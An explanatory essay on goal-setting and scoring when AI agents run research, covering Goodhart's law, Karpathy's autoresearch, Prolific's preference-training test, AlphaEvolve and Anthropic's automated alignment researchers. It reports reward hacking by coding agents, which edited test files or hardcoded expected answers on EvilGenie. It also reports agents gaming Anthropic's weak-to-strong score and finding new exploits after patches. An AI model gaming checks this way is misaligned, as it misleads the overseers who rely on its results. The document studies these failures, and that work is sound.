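# Who sets research goals when AI agents run the research

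## Research goals, scores and the human part in a research loop

A research agent is a language model that writes code, runs it and uses the output to decide what to do next. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes MLAgentBench, a 2023 test that gave agents small machine-learning problems in the style of data-science competitions and scored their solutions on held-out data. Agents in 2026 propose and run experiments repeatedly for days at a time, and a person may see nothing between the opening instructions and the final report.

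Somebody has to set the research goal, a statement of what people want from the research, such as "a safe new antibiotic". Nobody can check a thousand experiments against a phrase like that, so somebody also supplies a score, a number for the agent to raise or lower. For a few problems, such as making a program run faster, the score measures the goal itself. But the score is nearly always a proxy, a quantity measured in place of one that is harder to measure, and an agent can improve a proxy without advancing the research.

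### Four choices inside "setting the goal"

Setting a research goal involves four decisions, and different people or agents can make each of them. In the antibiotic example, someone picks the question by deciding which bacterium to attack and whether to look for a new molecule at all, when better use of old drugs might save more lives. Someone picks the score, perhaps how much a compound slows bacterial growth in a dish overnight. Someone picks the method, meaning which compounds to try and in what order. And someone gives the verdict on whether the best compound counts as an answer and whether to go on or stop.

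Bleach would do very well on that score. A chemist who chose the question and the score, and left only the method to an agent, would reject bleach when giving the verdict. If the agent also gave the verdict, by comparing the score with a threshold, it would report bleach as a success, even if its method were faultless.

The person's place in the process also limits what she can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents that act in digital and physical settings, notes that a person may set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, monitor, intervene during the run, inspect the final product or investigate an incident. Each role comes with different information and a different workload. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in one low-level command, and someone who inspects only the finished product may never learn which other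 questions the agent could have pursued.

### Inner and outer loops

A commuter wants a better way to get to work. Each morning she times a route door to door and keeps it if it beats the best so far. This is an inner loop, which proposes a candidate, tests it, and keeps or drops it based on its score. After a month she has a very fast route, but it runs along a road with no pavement. She decides that travel time is the wrong measure, or that she should ask to work from home two days a week. Timing more routes would not have led her to that decision. It came from the outer loop, the slower process that changes the inner loop's question, score or instructions.

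Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, take the same two-speed design from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication. In it, a fast inner loop keeps a system within acceptable bounds, and a slow outer loop changes the bounds when the fast one keeps failing. Wang and colleagues use this design to address what they call goal drift. Over a long run, an agent's working text fills with intermediate results and error messages, the original task becomes a small part of it, and the agent starts to satisfy local demands instead. They propose that the inner loop remind the agent of the original task at intervals and trigger new planning when the work strays. If the trouble persists, the outer loop rewords the goal, splits it up, or refers it to a person. They argue that a system that mixes the two jobs becomes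 either too rigid or free to drift. Theirs is a position paper that reasons by analogy from control theory, so it supports separating the two jobs better than it supports any particular remedy.

Different parties can control the two loops. In autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a person decides how results are scored and agents run the inner loop. In a system called SAGA, agents also rewrite the scoring functions.

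### In, on and before the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role. A human in the loop must approve each step before it happens. A human on the loop watches and can step in. A human before the loop only writes the instructions, then lets the agent work alone.

Usage is inconsistent, partly because "human in the loop" has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; to the debate over autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. The European Union's expert group on AI, whose definitions *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, counts intervention at the design stage as "on the loop". The group also concedes that intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. Terms for a human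 who acts before the loop starts came later. The software company Red Hat uses "Human-Before-the-Loop" in *Classifying human–AI agent interaction*. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) uses a similar term, "Human-on-the-Bridge", for an expert who, before the automated run begins, defines how to evaluate an agent.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's account, in which being "in" the loop and being "on" it differ in kind rather than in degree of control. A person in the loop is a working part of the process, which produces no output without her. A person on the loop stands outside the process and can prevent, change or override what it does. On their view, only the person on the loop oversees the process. An approver who routinely clicks through every request provides no oversight.

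Practice seems to have moved towards asking for human approval only at selected steps. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of loops for coding agents and found human approval in 36 percent of the loops, mostly where an action was destructive, touched live systems or money, or reached the outside world. It also cites evidence that users trust plausible-looking plans too readily, and concludes that the checkpoint belongs at the irreversible step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that if the agent asks only after acting irreversibly, the person is notified but has no control.

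None of these phrases identifies which of the four choices the person makes. A researcher who approves every command is in the loop for the method but may not have helped choose the question. Another researcher writes a page of instructions on Monday and reads the report on Friday. She sets the question and the score before the loop starts, then returns to give the verdict. If the work has to stop on Friday until she decides how it continues, her review is a decision gate. She probably has more influence over the direction of the research than the researcher who approves commands, with a small fraction of the effort.

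### Goodhart's law

Whoever picks the score faces a problem that the British economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975. Writing about monetary policy, he warned that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down when officials start to base policy on it. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Several different things can go wrong under that heading. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

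- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also chooses for luck. A team tries 200 versions of a model on one exam, and the winner owes part of its lead to the particular questions.
- Extremal: the search reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A formula predicts toxicity well for ordinary drug molecules, and the agent ends up proposing molecules unlike any behind the formula.
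- Causal: someone acts on the proxy directly, and the goal does not follow. Careful papers tend to be long, so an agent with a length target pads its papers.
- Adversarial: another party with a different aim exploits the proxy. An agent that gets credit for passing tests edits the test files.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category covers too much, and that the regressional kind may not be what Goodhart meant. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussion. The regressional kind still belongs on the list for a research loop, because it appears whenever a proxy is inexact, even if no one behaves badly. It is also the only kind whose size can be calculated with a few lines of arithmetic.

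### What a longer search does to the winner

Suppose an agent tests several candidates, each with a true value V. Each test adds a measurement error E, so the agent sees the score V + E and keeps the candidate with the highest score. Assume V and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The scores then follow a bell curve too, with standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, the highest of 100 averages 2.51 and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. Multiplying by √2 gives the expected winning score. Each score is the sum of V and E, which have the same distribution, so the winner's expected true value is half its score.

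| Candidates tested | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value of the best candidate in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More search does help here, since the winner of 1,000 candidates has about twice the true value of the winner of 10. But the overstatement, the score minus the true value, grows at the same pace, from 1.09 to 2.29, and the loop typically passes over a better candidate whose measurement error was less favorable. A held-out test exposes the overstatement because it measures the winner again, with a new error that averages zero. The winner of 1,000 should score about 2.29 on that test.

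A less accurate test makes the best result look better. If the spread of the error doubles, the winner of 1,000 scores about 7.25, but its expected true value drops to 1.45. Comparing two laboratories by their best scores would therefore favor the one with the worse test.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call regressional Goodhart the variant that seems easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In this example, the correction is to halve the score. This works only if someone knows the size of the errors and the shape of their distribution, which matters a great deal.

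When errors follow a bell curve, large ones are so rare that a very high score still needs real value behind it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens when large errors are less rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every t > 0, e^(tx) P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows. As before, the score is true value plus an independent error, and only candidates above some threshold are kept as the threshold rises. If the error is light-tailed (its tail has to fall somewhat faster than any exponential) and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the survivors rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above, and its tail is sufficiently thicker than that of the true value, the survivors'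 average true value falls back to the average of the whole pool, so in the limit selection does no better than picking at random. This happens because an extremely high score then usually comes from an extremely large error and an ordinary true value. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart.

A simple bug can have much the same effect. Suppose V and E are normal, as in the table, but the scoring program returns 100 for one candidate in 1,000, regardless of its true value. With 10 candidates the bug rarely appears, and the winner's expected true value is 1.08. With 100 it is 1.60. With 1,000, a candidate wins because of the bug 63 percent of the time, and the expected true value drops to 0.84. With 10,000 it is practically zero. An error capped at 100 is not strictly heavy-tailed, but within this range it does the same damage. Past some point, more search lowers the winner's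 expected true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) conclude in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score among the top scores goes with a lower true value.

It is not known how often real scores have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, on 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They add that their theorems about selection assume errors are independent of true value, which is probably not the case for real errors. The finding is at most slightly reassuring for research agents, because a speed score that divides the old running time by the new one will be enormous if an agent finds any way to bring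 the measured time close to zero.

### Two ways for research to follow the score

An agent that tampers with the clock is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that does not serve the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set adversarial effects aside because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to produce them, but it warned that later models might be. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) collects reports of later models that were powerful enough. One report concerns EvilGenie, a set of programming problems in which an agent can write the expected answers into its program or edit the test files. Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Claude Code (Anthropic's) both did explicit reward hacking there.

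Research can also shift toward what is easy to measure even when every agent behaves perfectly. Agents make quick progress on outcome-gradable problems, where a program can score success automatically, so people give them more of those problems and the rest wait. Each result is sound and would pass a held-out test, so checking results one at a time can't reveal that the choice of questions was skewed.

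Some evidence suggests that the conditions for such a shift exist. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes one family of tests built on execution, such as MLE-Bench with its 75 data-science competitions, and attributes agents' credible results on these tests to the clear signal the tasks give. A second family covers the earlier, generative part of research, where verification is weaker. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys past experiments and likewise classifies a large group as automatically verifiable tasks. This is evidence about where people can measure agents, but it does not establish that laboratories have moved their effort there or dropped anything valuable to do so.

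### Christiano's argument about easily measured goals

The best-known argument for expecting such a shift predates research agents. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made it in March 2019, in the first part of *What failure looks like*, titled "You get what you measure", which is about society as a whole.

1. Trial and error works for goals that one can measure over a short time. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which succeed. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is different, because it takes an understanding of why an action would lead to a good outcome.
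2. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap, since it can try a huge number of strategies.
3. Institutions already lean towards what they can count, and the new force adds to the old one.
4. People will build proxies for what they care about, and under enough pressure the proxies will come apart from it. Police forces that must reduce complaints can end up suppressing them.
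5. For a while people will notice and repair the proxies. As the system grows more complex, repair becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and needs trial and error of its own, which again aims at something easy to measure.

Christiano concludes that people's reasoning about the future they want gradually loses influence over events, and that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong.

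His contrast between reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge of the world applies directly to research. Premises 1 and 2 carry over with little strain, because an inner loop is trial and error against a score. Premise 3 is plausible for any laboratory that has to justify its budget. The argument depends most on premise 5, which has the least support. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, found the original unclear on why people would not stop the trend in time, and supplied reasons: whoever gives up the measurable target first falls behind the others, people who profit from the arrangement resist changing it, and the situation may be ambiguous for a long time because many things will be getting better.

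The objection most relevant to research agents is about their generality. To exploit a measure in the real world for months, while people try to stop it, an agent has to account for many things that nobody measures. An agent that understands that much should also be able to follow a loosely worded instruction, as a good doctoral student does, so there seems to be little reason to give it only goals that can be measured.

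A defender of Christiano can answer that the understanding is inside the agent, while people still choose among agents by results they can check. Reviewers can't distinguish an agent that adds to knowledge from one that writes reports they rate highly, and selection will favour the second wherever the two differ. Agents train largely on short tasks with clear marks, so the disagreement depends on an empirical question, which is whether they carry over to long tasks without such marks the habit of doing what the person asked or the habit of doing what gets good marks. If they carry over the habit of doing what the person asked, people can hand over vague research goals fairly safely, and premise 5 is much weaker.

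Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a different doubt in a comment on Clarke's essay, suggesting that the measurable goal may sometimes be the better choice. Clarke's example was crime-prediction software with a racial bias. Shah asked whether people who weighed all the effects would prefer more crime, higher costs and human bias instead of the software's. Clarke granted the point but added that each such choice may also entrench the system and set a precedent for the next, a harm that is hard to quantify. A laboratory that moves its people to problems with gradable outcomes may likewise benefit this year but later find that few of them know how to work on anything else.

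## Karpathy's autoresearch, where a person fixes the score

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, released autoresearch in March 2026. It gives a coding agent the single task of training a small language model as well as possible in five minutes on one graphics processor. The training program is about 630 lines long and is cut down from nanochat, Karpathy's code for training language models cheaply. In his announcement, reproduced in Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, Karpathy says the aim is the fastest possible research progress "without any of your own involvement".

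### The three files and the loop

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, divides the work among three files:

- `prepare.py` downloads the text, builds the tokenizer (which cuts text into the chunks a model reads) and contains the function that computes the score. Nobody edits it.
- `train.py` holds the model and its training procedure. The agent may change anything in it.
- `program.md` holds the agent's instructions in ordinary English. The person edits this one.

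A version of *autoresearch* adapted for Apple computers shows what the instructions ask for. The agent first runs the training program unchanged to get a baseline, and then repeats these steps:

1. Edit `train.py` to try an idea, and save the change in git, a system that records every version of a program.
2. Train for five minutes and read the score. Kill any run that takes more than ten minutes. If the program crashes, repair a simple mistake or drop the idea.
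3. Write one line in a results table with the score, the memory used, a short description, and "keep", "discard" or "crash".
4. If the change is worth keeping, build on it. If not, restore the previous version.

The instructions forbid the agent to ask whether it should continue, because the person may be asleep. If it runs out of ideas, it must think harder, reread the code or try something more radical, and keep working until someone interrupts it. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) relays a user's report that GPT-5.4 did not follow the instruction to loop forever, while Claude Opus 4.6 ran for more than 12 hours and 118 experiments.

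The five-minute limit allows about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. It also makes the experiments comparable, since a bigger model gets no extra time. Karpathy acknowledges that the agent finds the best model for one particular machine, so results from different machines can't be compared. The limit also favours models that learn quickly over models that would be better after a week of training.

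### Bits per byte

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model would need to store one byte of text that it did not train on. In plain English text, a byte is one character. A model that predicts text better can store it in fewer bits, so a lower score is better.

The model reads text in tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, that token costs −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of a half and about ten for one in a thousand. *Byte Language Models* (2026) writes the whole measure as

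bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × (L ÷ ln 2)

where L is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, the usual training loss. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits.

The first factor corrects for token length, since a model with a larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which are harder to predict. *Parameter Golf* (2026) gives about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. Suppose two models with these vocabularies both need one bit per byte. Their losses per token are 2.4 × ln 2 = 1.66 and 3.7 × ln 2 = 2.56, so the second model's loss is about 54% higher even though both compress the text equally well. Karpathy chose bits per byte so that the agent could change the architecture and still get a fair comparison.

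*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) quotes Karpathy and other researchers calling bits per byte independent of the tokenizer, and argues that they are wrong. The tokenizer affects how many tokens each byte takes and how many bits the model uses for each token. This matters little in a normal autoresearch run, where the tokenizer is in the file that nobody edits. The ratio of tokens to bytes stays fixed, so bits per byte ranks the experiments exactly as the plain loss would. The objection matters more to someone who shrinks the vocabulary between runs, as Karpathy suggests for small computers.

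### What the agents gained

The progress chart that Tan reproduces covers 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. Most of the kept changes adjusted existing settings, such as halving the batch of text that the model processes at each step, making the network a layer deeper and changing several learning rates. In another overnight session, the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

The last improvement on Karpathy's chart came from changing the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, from 42 to 137. A reader pointed this out in a Hacker News discussion opened by simonpure. The change teaches nothing about training language models, and the agent kept it because of a lucky result. This is a nearly pure case of regressional Goodhart, where choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. In a later session, neither the new seed nor a gradual warm-up of the learning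 rate, which the agent had also kept, helped again. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* reports that people who scaled up the loop consider over-optimising the validation score its central weakness.

The best check on this is to test whether the gains hold on a different model and a different measure, which Karpathy did. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that an agent worked for two days, tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. The agent worked on a 12-layer network. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer network and measured how long eight processors took to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 percent. That level is defined by a score called CORE, which combines 22 tests and was not part of the agent's target.

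The CORE results are reassuring because the new version scored higher despite training on less text. Karpathy's five training runs of it averaged 0.2690, compared with 0.2571 for his seven runs of the old version. The old scores ranged over 0.016, so one run of each version would have been weak evidence. If the new scores varied about as much as the old ones, the difference between the averages is nearly four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. A second entry from autoresearch reduced the time to 1.65 hours on 14 March, according to RepoPilot, an automated summary of the code.

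These gains came from a private version of autoresearch, and both networks are very small by commercial standards. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to do the same at scale, with swarms of agents that tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones, while humans "(optionally) contribute on the edges". He grants that this is far more complex than tuning 630 lines of code, but calls it "just engineering". The jump from 12 layers to 24 supports the first step of that plan but provides little evidence about the later ones.

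Kahn reported that critics thought Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning of models that Google and Microsoft have practised for years. In the discussion that simonpure opened, a commenter asked how the agent would compare with a standard tuning algorithm given the same number of five-minute runs. Karpathy did not offer that comparison, but replied that the agent can rewrite any code, learns from each result before choosing the next experiment, and needs nobody to set up the search. He also conceded that the models seemed "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open, and attributed the absence of novel research half to the models' ability and half to how people use them.

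### What the person keeps

Karpathy decides the question (how to train a small model well in a short time) and the score. He also limits the agent to editing one file and training for five minutes per run, with no new software packages and no dramatic rise in memory use. The agent chooses which ideas to try and in what order. It also decides whether to keep each change, and Karpathy tries to guide that decision with written instructions that convey some of his research taste.

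Karpathy gives the agent a simplicity rule. An improvement of 0.001 is probably not worth twenty lines of ugly code, but it is worth keeping if it comes from deleting code. If the score stays level and the code gets much simpler, the agent should keep the change. Senior programmers apply a similar standard when they review a junior's work. The rule gives examples but no formula, so the agent has to judge how much ugliness an improvement in bits per byte justifies, and no program checks that judgment.

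The ban on editing the evaluation file is also just an instruction. Karpathy tells users to disable the agent's permission checks before starting, so the file stays fixed only if the agent follows that instruction. Anyone who checked the git history would see a breach.

People decide whether an agent's overnight discovery enters the shared *nanochat* code, in a second review with stricter standards than the agent's. A change must work for models of every depth, and the leaderboard's rules allow the maintainers to reject an improvement that is "gnarly" or too esoteric.

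Other groups have since tightened the written rules. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 runs in two weeks to reduce the number of steps a small model needs to reach a target loss. They got it down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. For a later test, Prime Intellect wrote a rulebook, also called `program.md`, under which a record counts only if the average loss over the runs meets a threshold for statistical significance. This should make it much harder to set a record with a lucky random seed.

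### Prolific's test with 305 people

In language-model training, the score at least measures something the researcher wants. In May 2026 Prolific, which sells researchers access to paid human participants, tried the loop on a task where the score is a proxy for what people like. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes the test in three stages.

The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, had to use preference training to improve SmolLM2, a small chatbot model with 360 million parameters. The training data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of paired answers where GPT-4 had marked the better answer in each pair. The training method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with the original model as the reference point. The score was the share of held-out pairs on which training had shifted the model towards GPT-4's choice.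 The untrained model scores 0.500 by construction, since it has not shifted.

Over about eight hours, the agent ran 50 experiments, five of which failed for technical reasons. It tried learning rates, optimiser settings, noise added to the inputs and several forms of the training loss. Experiment 18 reached 0.508, the only result above 0.500, but the agent could not repeat it. The agent kept or dropped each change after a single run, so it could not tell a real gain from a fluke. Later experiments built on experiment 18, but the score fell back. Prolific kept two recipes from this stage, one with roughly default settings (0.464) and the agent's final choice (0.492), which was slightly worse than no training on the score the agent was using.

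A researcher then showed the results to the same model in a conversation and asked it to take stock and propose something the loop had not explored. Within minutes, Claude suggested using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and dropping the pairs in which GPT-4 had rated the two answers almost equally. The new recipe scored 0.628, and a version with more added weights, which Claude proposed without further prompting, scored 0.648. The researcher had spent about five minutes on it.

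After experiment 10, the agent had already named LoRA as one of four options to explore next, along with the optimiser, the batch shape and input noise. It then tried the other three but never came back to LoRA in 40 experiments.

For the last stage, Prolific's *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* reports 1,507 judgements by 305 people, covering every pair of models. People compared the models' answers to 50 everyday prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. The win rates in the table exclude ties. "Strength" comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which is fitted to all the comparisons at once so that an AI model of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

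| Model | Origin of the recipe | Score | Win rate against the untrained model (95% interval) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 0.500 | – | 0.81 |
| A | near-default settings | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2–61.0) | 0.86 |
| B | agent alone | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2–60.8) | 1.04 |
| C | agent, after the researcher's question | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6–74.2) | 1.17 |
| D | as C, with more added weights | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9–67.9) | 1.11 |

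People clearly preferred both C and D to the untrained model and to A. These were the only four of the ten comparisons in which human preference followed the score by more than chance could explain. The other six showed no clear preference, and two of them fit poorly with Prolific's account. B, the agent's own choice, won 65 to 62 against C and 67 to 58 against D. In these direct comparisons with the model the unaided loop had produced, a score increase of 0.136 or 0.156 made no difference that people could detect.

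Prolific reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the score and human preference, which it calls strong. With four models, 0.80 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. Four of the 24 possible orders match the human ranking at least that closely, so a random order would do so one time in six. Adding the untrained model, which was ranked last by people and third by the score, lowers the correlation to 0.60.

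Prolific argues that, of the top two models, D has the better score but people prefer C, because D had more capacity to copy GPT-4's preference for long answers with headings and lists. The technical report says that people's judgments separate C and D statistically. But in its own table, D beats C in their direct match by 62 to 57, with 31 ties, and C comes first overall only because it did better against the other models. The participants' comments don't settle the matter either, since they praised detail and structure more often than brevity or a natural tone.

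The explanation may still hold for some kinds of prompt. People chose the lower-scoring model in 24 of 40 cases on emotional tone, but in only 21 of 72 on personal advice. Some of the score's failures were obvious. When asked for a haiku about autumn, D wrote many stanzas that repeated the same lines about leaves, and all three judges preferred B's three-line poem.

The second stage does not prove that the loop needs a person. This was one run, on one small model, and Prolific did not vary the researcher's question to find out which part of it helped. The question contained no expert knowledge, so, as Prolific suggests, a script that asked it every ten experiments might have done as well. The researcher's contribution was to make the agent pause, because an agent told never to stop has no set point for checking whether it is searching in the right place. Here that omission wasted far more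 than the five minutes it took to fix. The human judges, by contrast, tested whether the score was worth raising at all. Prolific sells human judgement, so it has an interest in both findings, though it published the ratings, and its own report includes the figures that weaken its case.

### AlphaEvolve and loose evaluators

A fixed score seems safer in mathematics, where calculation alone can show, for example, whether a packing of circles is denser than the old record. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, relies on this kind of check. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs each candidate and returns one or more numbers. Gemini models propose edits, and the evaluator scores them. A database keeps a variety of good programs for the models to build on, whereas autoresearch follows a single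 line. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed by the 1969 method it beat.

The mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors, including Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano, then tried the system on 67 problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the system matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. The paper also describes searches that found flaws in the evaluator instead of solutions, typically because the evaluator tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a problem calls for a function that is never negative and the evaluator checks a thousand points, the search can find a function that dips below zero between those points and still scores very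 well.

These mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted, but translating it into code introduced an error, because a computer can't check infinitely many points. They could fix the error, for instance by proving a bound on what the function does between the points, and they could check the final answer by ordinary proof, regardless of its score. Prolific's researchers didn't have these options, because no proof can establish that an answer is pleasant to read.

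### From experimenter to research director

*The AutoResearch Moment* (2026), a position paper published ten days after Karpathy's release, uses it to argue that the human role is moving "from experimenter to research director". Agents can now run experiments so easily that a successful run proves little by itself. A scientist is responsible for the claim she bases on the runs, and for whether the evidence is strong enough to support it. The paper calls this the claim-governance thesis. It rests on the judgement that current agents are good at short searches but poor at keeping their evidence in order over long ones. Prolific's agent, which built on a result it could not reproduce, fits that description well.

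The paper therefore proposes that a director publish six things along with the usual article and finished model: an objective sheet, program boundaries, a discovery trace, a verification ledger, a provenance bundle and a role map. It does not test whether these additions help reviewers catch bad claims.

Autoresearch shows why someone might want a fuller record of an agent's work. Its `program.md` states the objective and the boundaries, but the git history leaves out discarded attempts. When the agent drops a change, it resets the code, and the instructions tell it to keep the results table out of git. A colleague who receives only the finished branch of Karpathy's 83 experiments will see the 15 changes that survived, with no sign of the 68 other attempts. She needs that number to judge how much of the gain is luck. A verification ledger would have to include the repeat runs, such as the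 session in which the new seed did not help.

The role map may be the hardest to fill in honestly. According to the paper, the director's contribution is the objectives and limits she sets. But Tan quotes Karpathy as saying that his `program.md`, the one file reserved for the human, was already "90% AI written".

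## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, where people choose the problem and the score

Karpathy's agent worked alone on a task that engineers already understood well. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave teams of agents open problems in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. People chose each problem and created the method for scoring it, and the agents did nearly everything in between. Anthropic published two such studies, in April and August, and both varied how much direction people gave the agents.

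### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April problem is called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so researchers use two language models instead, with the weaker one in the human's role. The weaker model labels the training examples, getting many of them wrong, and the stronger model has to learn from those labels. If the stronger model simply copies the labels, it also learns the weaker model's mistakes. The research problem is to find a training method that makes the stronger model perform as well as it would have with correct labels.

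Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used pairs of chatbot answers, and the models had to predict which answer people preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The score was performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "ceiling" is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and "method" is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels with the method being tested. Suppose the teacher is 60 percent accurate and the ceiling is 80 percent. A method that gets the student to 64.6 percent recovers 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.23. A method that gets the student to 79.4 percent has a PGR of 0.97, and one that leaves the student below 60 percent has a negative PGR.

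Dividing by the gap makes results comparable across tasks, but it also magnifies noise when the gap is small. With a teacher at 76 percent and the same ceiling, one extra point of accuracy gained by chance would raise the PGR by 0.25. This is one reason to pick two models whose accuracies are far apart, as Wen and colleagues did.

PGR can be calculated only because people already have the correct labels. Someone supervising a system smarter than herself would lack the labels needed to calculate the ceiling in the formula. The researchers made the problem outcome-gradable by choosing a version whose answers they knew.

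### Nine agents and two researchers

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, the existing implementations of the earlier methods, a forum for posting findings and a place to share code. An agent could send its student's predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR. After five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours, the agents' best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

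The difference is very large, but the conditions were unequal. The two researchers tuned known methods rather than trying to invent new ones. At eight hours a day, they would have worked about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they chose among methods using the same test data that produced the winner's reported score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set. Some of the 0.97 is probably luck from selecting the highest score, though nobody knows how much.

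Agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The team had predicted none of them, and when it patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The team had also built two other sets of problems, one on checking mathematical answers and one on checking computer code, but kept both out of the search because agents could score well on them while ignoring the weak teacher. Testing on harder questions of the same type did not expose this, because those questions contained the same patterns that agents exploited. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, states that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the score, and calls human oversight essential.

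The team then tested two of the best methods from the chat task on the held-out maths and code problems, changing the settings but not the methods. The first recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The second recovered 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

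A trial at production scale was less successful. The team adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues' technical report, this method had earlier scored 0.78. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, partly from the strong model's own predictions, and corrects the labels accordingly. On the production data, those predictions gave too weak a signal to correct much, and the team had tried only one simple way of eliciting them. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* instead reported that the winning method's effect "vanished", and Anthropic's summary also describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective. If the technical report is right, the 0.97 method has not been tried in production, and whether it would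 work there is unknown.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten familiar faults of language models instead of a single problem. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small open model, and each proposal got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

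On each of three to five benchmarks, researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result a method closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57 percent but the geometric mean is 40 percent. If it closes nothing on one of them, its score is zero, so agents had to find methods that improved results on every benchmark.

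| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Asserts under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
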